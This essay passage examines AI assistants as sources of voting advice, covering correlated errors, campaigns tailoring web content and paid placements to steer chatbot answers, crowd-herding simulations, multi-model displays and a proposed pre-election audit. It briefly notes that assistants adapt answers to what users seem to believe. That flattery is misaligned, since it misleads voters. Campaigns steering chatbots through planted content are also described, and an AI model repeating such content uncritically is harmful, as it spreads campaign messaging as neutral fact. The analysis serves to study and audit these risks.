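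For a school board race, such a record might give each candidate's answers to the same 20 questions, with a link to the evidence and the date of the last check. It should also show when a candidate hasn't answered a question, so that an assistant doesn't guess her answer from her party.

A shared database would contain some mistakes, and every assistant would repeat them. Suppose three assistants use separate sources, each misstates a candidate's position 10% of the time, and their mistakes are unrelated. If they all switched to a database that is wrong 2% of the time, each would make fewer mistakes, but the chance that all three misstate the same position would rise from 0.1% to 2%.

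| | Separate sources | Shared database |
|---|---|---|
| One assistant wrong | 10% | 2% |
| At least two of three wrong | 2.8% | 2% |
| All three wrong | 0.1% | 2% |

The database makes a voter who asks one assistant five times less likely to be misinformed. But if the database is wrong, the voter can't discover the error by asking the other two assistants. Losing this check probably matters less in practice than in the table, because assistants already share some mistakes. Anyone can also inspect a public database, and one correction fixes every assistant's answer.

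The database could tilt advice even if every entry were correct, because someone has to choose the questions. In the German study, matching voters on only taxes, immigration and climate gave the AfD 19% of recommendations, though the party received just under 15% of reported votes. If every assistant relied on these three questions, all would share this tilt.

Assistants might also match voters with the wrong parties even when they have accurate information about the parties' positions. Researchers could test this by repeating the study after giving Gemini the experts' figures for each German party. If Gemini still recommended the AfD to 29% of people, missing or mistaken information could not be the main cause of that result.

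Candidates' stated positions also need checking against their records. When Hall asked GPT-5.4 about a Florida congressional primary, it reported that one candidate cared about affordability, but didn't check his voting record or his donors. Journalists do this work, but many newspapers block AI companies' crawlers. In Japan, Asahi Shimbun and Nikkei have each sued the AI search company Perplexity for $14.9 million. Hall recommends that publishers negotiate licences or structured feeds instead of blocking AI. He discloses that he is a paid adviser to Meta, which has its own assistant and could benefit from such deals. Access to news probably wouldn't by itself stop models from favouring the Japanese Communist Party, since they still did so with web search switched off.

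Assistants should also tell users which information comes from a party. The models in Japan sometimes mistook party pages for news, but companies don't have to rely on a model to identify these pages. Miyazaki and Hall sorted the models' citations using a list of the 11 parties' official web addresses. An assistant could use a similar list to label party pages, or to look for an independent source before relying on a party page. The list would not catch an article that a campaign had paid another website to publish.

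### Campaigns that write for chatbots

Dustin Lloyd, a Democratic candidate for Missouri's state legislature, found that chatbots gave only basic information about him. According to The Straits Times' *US politicians are trying to change what chatbots say about them* (2026), one chatbot recommended his primary opponent, Tanya Lakins, citing her focus on small businesses. Lloyd also wanted to help small businesses. He added questions and answers about himself to his website, and the chatbot then favoured him.

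Lloyd's changes may have made the comparison fairer by filling a gap. But they may not have caused the switch, because chatbots sometimes change their recommendation when nothing has changed. In the German study, Gemini did so for 15% of people.

Lloyd used CampSight, a tool from the progressive group Run for Something. It also advised him to improve his presence on Wikipedia and Ballotpedia. In Marketplace's *Candidates campaign for AI attention* (2026), Jordan Haines, who leads the team that built CampSight, says candidates have "an immense amount of control" over chatbots' answers. But in the New York Times article that The Straits Times republished, Beth Simone Noveck, a professor at Northeastern University who studies democracy and AI, says the models' unpredictability makes their answers very hard to control.

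Better-funded campaigns could go much further than Lloyd. The Jerusalem Post's *US political candidates tailor messages for AI models used by voters* describes a strategy that the firm Visigent pitched to Mike Minogue, the Republican challenger for governor of Massachusetts. The strategy included hundreds of policy pages and paid placements on websites that chatbots already cite. Visigent would track chatbots' answers and keep changing the content until the answers reflected Minogue's platform. There is no evidence that the campaign adopted the strategy. Such services can cost tens of thousands of dollars a month.

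Paid placements would make it harder for voters to check one assistant against another, because two assistants could cite different websites that the same campaign had paid. Campaign messages can already reach several assistants at once. When the research company Caucus AI asked three chatbots about Mary Peltola, a Democratic Senate candidate in Alaska, all three repeated her slogan, "Fish. Family. Freedom."

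Caucus AI also found that new text on Wikipedia took about 12 minutes to appear in a chatbot's answer. Someone could add a false claim on election day, and chatbots might repeat it before volunteer editors removed it. Assistants could reduce this risk by ignoring recent edits to candidates' pages until editors have had time to check them, but they would then miss some real news.

### Giving different voters different advice

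*One AI Signal, Many Human Judgments* (Lu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) simulates what happens when people don't all get the same answer from AI. Sixty people take turns judging whether a news story is true. Each has a private impression that is right 70% of the time, and also sees an AI prediction and all earlier judgments. The AI is right 85% of the time in one version and 60% in the other.

If everyone sees the same prediction from the more accurate AI, the odds that it is right are 0.85/0.15, or about 5.7 to 1, while the odds for a private impression are only 2.3 to 1. So even the first person should follow the AI when her own impression differs. Others then can't infer her impression from her judgment, so the next person is in the same position. All 60 people end up agreeing on the basis of a single AI prediction.

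Lu and colleagues tested two remedies. The first gave each person a separate AI prediction, equally accurate but with unrelated mistakes. The second kept the shared prediction but called in an expert, who always knew the truth, if the group took unusually long to agree. Slow agreement suggests that the prediction is wrong, because people's own impressions conflict more often with a wrong prediction than with a correct one.

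They also simulated a mixed crowd in which 60% of people gave the AI 0.4 times the weight its accuracy justified, and the other 40% gave it 2.5 times the justified weight.

| Accuracy of the AI | Crowd right with a shared prediction | Crowd right with separate predictions |
|---|---|---|
| 85% | 85% | 99% |
| 60% | 77% | 88% |

Expert review was less reliable because people who trusted the AI too much often led the crowd to settle on an answer quickly. With the more accurate AI, the expert stepped in only 13% of the time. When that AI was wrong, the crowd recovered 31% of the time with expert review and 19% without it.

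These results depend on the simulation's assumptions. From an earlier experiment with real people, Lu and colleagues estimated that only about 20% trusted the AI at least as much as their own impression, so simulating a crowd in which 40% greatly overtrust it may exaggerate the problem. In the simulation, a news story is also either true or false, and people see each other's judgments, whereas voters cast secret ballots.

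But separate advice can also protect a secret ballot. In the earlier example of a town trying to choose the cheaper of two repair plans, 10% of voters copy an adviser who is right 80% of the time, and the rest are right 55% of the time. If all the followers get the same recommendation, the majority in a large electorate is right 80% of the time. If each follower gets a separate, equally accurate recommendation, and the mistakes are unrelated, about 57.5% of votes are correct on every question, so the majority is almost always right.

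Real models would give less varied advice. Suppose all the recommendations are identical on 56% of questions and unrelated on the rest. Their errors would then have a correlation of 0.56, as Hossain and colleagues found for three leading models on another task. The majority would be right about 89% of the time, roughly halfway between the results for identical and independent advice. Other patterns of shared errors could give a different figure.

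Giving people different advice may also be unfair to those who get the wrong answer. If every version of the advice is right 80% of the time, each voter has the same chance of good advice. But suppose a company's best model is right 90% of the time, and the company gives half its users a model that is right 80% of the time. Those users are twice as likely to be misled, in order to make the majority more reliable. Few would agree to this if asked, and doing it secretly would be deceptive. Everyone should get the correct answer to questions with a known answer, such as the deadline for mail ballots.

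Varied advice is easier to defend when several options suit a voter equally well. For example, three Japanese parties opposed changing the constitution. An assistant could have picked one of them at random without treating any voter worse than if it had always picked the Communists, though naming all three would still be better.

### Showing one voter several answers

A website could show every voter several models' answers instead of giving different people different advice. Sasahara, Naito and Fujie (2026) point out in *A latent dimension of Condorcet's jury theorem for multiple AI advisers* that even good advisers will often disagree. Suppose five assistants are each right 80% of the time on yes-or-no questions, and their mistakes are unrelated. The majority is right 94% of the time, but the assistants split three to two 26% of the time.

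How far a voter should trust the majority depends on the split:

| Assistants' answers | Probability that the majority is right |
|---|---|
| 5 to 0 | 99.9% |
| 4 to 1 | 98.5% |
| 3 to 2 | 80% |

When five assistants split three to two, the two in the minority cancel out two in the majority, so the split is no better evidence than a single assistant's answer.

As the number of advisers grows, a correct majority and a visible split (at least two advisers on each side) both become almost certain. Sasahara and colleagues prove that if each adviser is right less than 80% of the time, the split eventually becomes more likely than the correct majority. If each is right 70% of the time, this happens once there are 14 advisers. Few voters would consult 14 assistants, but a product could easily send one model the same question 14 times.

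A display that shows disagreement without explaining it could make a reliable answer look doubtful. Sasahara and colleagues suggest telling users how much disagreement to expect, and testing whether it helps to show the margin or a combined answer. They haven't tested this with people. They also limit their proposal to questions with a right answer, since a combined answer on a contested policy could hide legitimate disagreement. For example, a panel of models could help a voter find out what a school bond costs, but it couldn't settle whether the schools are worth the money.

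Tsuchiya and Baba (2026), in *More Isn't Always Better*, tested how people use several AI advisers. In their main experiment, 260 people judged 50 cases each, with advice from one, three or five simple AI models that were each right 70% of the time. The tasks were predicting someone's income, whether a defendant would reoffend, or whether a person would want a second date. People made better decisions with three advisers than with one on income and dating, but not on reoffending. With five advisers, they did not do significantly better than with one on any task.

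People found unanimous advice hard to resist. On the income task, those who started with the right answer kept it 21% of the time when all three advisers were wrong, compared with 60% when two were wrong. When five advisers split three to two, people's accuracy did not improve significantly after they saw the advice, as the table above would suggest.

Unanimity is also much weaker evidence that an answer is right when models share mistakes. All nine models in Kohli's study were wrong on 51 of 1,000 questions. If their mistakes had been independent, they would all have been wrong on fewer than one. More sophisticated ways of combining the answers recovered at most 11% of the accuracy lost to shared mistakes, even when Kohli gave them the correct answers. *LLM-SoccerArena* (2026) compared seven models' forecasts for 104 football matches and found an average correlation of 0.943. This doesn't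 prove that the models made the same mistakes, because good forecasters should mostly agree on which team is the favourite, but averaging all seven forecasts barely improved on a typical model.

Chatbots from different companies may still give the same advice. Kim and colleagues found that older models from Google and the company Writer gave the same wrong answer on 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong, although no public information directly links the two. A website that shows voters several AI answers should therefore also include a non-AI source, such as the official voter guide or a voting advice application.

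### Deciding before asking

Voters can protect some of their independence by forming a view before they consult an assistant. Lu and colleagues reanalysed the earlier experiment on news stories and found that an AI prediction had about as much influence as 3.5 other people's judgments if participants saw it after forming their own impression, and about as much as six if they saw it first.

Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond AI advice*, went further and kept the two judgments completely separate. A person and an AI each judge a case alone. If they agree, their answer stands, and if they disagree, a second person, who hasn't seen the AI's answer, breaks the tie. The researchers tested this method by recombining decisions that people had already made in ten datasets, on tasks such as diagnosing skin cancer and spotting false headlines. The method was more accurate than showing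 people the AI's advice in all ten datasets, by 0.2 to 6.6 percentage points, and by 4.45 points overall.

The method works mainly because people who disagree with an AI tend to stick to their own answer. When the AI was right and they were wrong, they switched only 34% of the time, whereas tie-breakers sided with the AI 71% of the time. But tie-breakers were worse at rejecting bad advice, so when the AI was wrong, the method was about 12 points less accurate than showing people the AI's advice. The method was still more accurate overall because the AI was right 77% of the time.

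A voter could try this on the question of which repair plan is cheaper. She would write down her answer, then ask an assistant without revealing it, since assistants tend to adapt to what a user seems to believe. If they disagreed, she would ask a friend who hadn't used an assistant. Suppose she and her friend are each right 55% of the time and the assistant 80%, with unrelated mistakes. If the assistant is right, she goes wrong only when both people are wrong. If it is wrong, she gets the right answer only when both people are right:

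0.8 × (1 − 0.45²) + 0.2 × 0.55² ≈ 0.70

She would be right 70% of the time, which is better than deciding alone but worse than copying the assistant. The electorate gains more, because when the assistant is wrong, 30% of the people who use this method still vote for the cheaper plan, while none of those who copy the assistant do. A wrong assistant could therefore mislead a large majority only if more than about 20% of voters used the method, compared with 9% if they simply copied.

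The friend has to be independent, though. If he asks the same assistant and copies its answer, he will break every tie in its favor, and the voter will end up with the same choice as if she had copied it herself.

The method also works badly when people know almost nothing. Berger and colleagues found that it did worse than showing people AI advice with an explanation in three of 16 comparisons. All three came from a task where unaided people were right only 51% of the time. A voter who has never heard of any of the candidates for judge is in a similar position. She can still write down what she wants from a judge before she asks the assistant, then check that its answer addresses it. On questions of value, she has no reason to count the assistant's opinion.

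### An audit before an election

Before an election, officials or researchers could measure how similar the assistants' advice is on the measures and races on the ballot. The plan below is for an imaginary state with ten ballot measures, five races and six widely used assistants.

1. Ask about all 15 contests, so that the results don't depend on which ones the auditors choose. Add 300 factual questions about candidates and voting rules, and confirm the answers with official records. If 12% of answers are wrong, as in ISD's English test, each assistant will make about 36 mistakes, enough for a rough estimate of error correlation.
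2. Survey 400 voters who represent the electorate. Ask what matters to them, in their own words, and how they would vote. Then pay them to read the official guide, which BallotBot also used, and ask again. With their consent, use their anonymous descriptions of their priorities as the voter profiles.
3. Use their choices after reading the guide as the benchmark for the measures. For the races, also use a published formula that matches voters to candidates by position.
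4. Ask each assistant about each contest twice for every profile, reversing the order of the options the second time. That makes 72,000 requests. Ask each factual question three times, for another 5,400. If an assistant refuses, count the refusal, then ask it once to go by the voter's stated priorities.
5. Repeat a tenth of the requests in the ordinary apps. Run for Something Action's *CampSight* advertises that it tests chatbots in a browser because their answers differ from those sent through developer interfaces.
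6. For each contest, report consistency, kappa, refusals and tilt, and for the races also report concentration. For the factual questions, report error rates, error correlation and the effective number of assistants.

The number of requests is manageable. During the 2024 presidential campaign, Cen and colleagues collected more than 16 million answers, according to Fortune.

Auditors also need to check whether assistants share mistakes only because some questions are hard. Kohli tested this by shuffling each model's mistakes among questions of similar difficulty and recalculating the correlation between models' mistakes. It fell from 0.39 to an average of 0.06, so difficulty explained little of the original correlation.

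The auditors should publish every result, but they also need a threshold for warning the public. They could issue a warning when the assistants' combined tilt would change the margin by at least one percentage point, assuming a follow rate of 4%, the top of the range estimated earlier for the US. By the margin formula, that requires a tilt of at least 12.5 points.

Suppose 52% of the surveyed voters support a school bond after reading the guide, and three of the assistants have nearly all the users.

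| Assistant | Share of users | Recommends yes | Tilt (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60% | 72% | +20 |
| B | 30% | 62% | +10 |
| C | 10% | 42% | −10 |

The combined tilt, weighted by users, is 0.6 × 20 + 0.3 × 10 − 0.1 × 10 = 14 points. With 400 profiles, the margin of error is about five points, so the tilt is unlikely to be due to chance. At a follow rate of 4%, the bond's margin would be about 1.1 points higher than if the same voters had relied on the guide, so the auditors would issue a warning.

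If only 45% of the voters had supported the bond before reading the guide, the assistants' advice would raise its margin by 1.7 points compared with no advice. But about a third of that increase would also have occurred if those voters had read the guide, so that part is not a sign of bad advice.

In a local race where 10% of voters might follow an assistant, the threshold would fall to five points. That is about equal to the margin of error, so the auditors would need about 1,600 profiles to halve that margin.

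Auditors should respond faster to wrong facts. If at least half the assistants give the same wrong deadline, the auditors should tell the companies and election officials that day. They could run the full audit six weeks before the election and repeat a small part of it every week, because campaigns can change what assistants find at any time. They should keep the exact wording of the questions secret until the polls close, so that companies and campaigns can't tailor answers to them.
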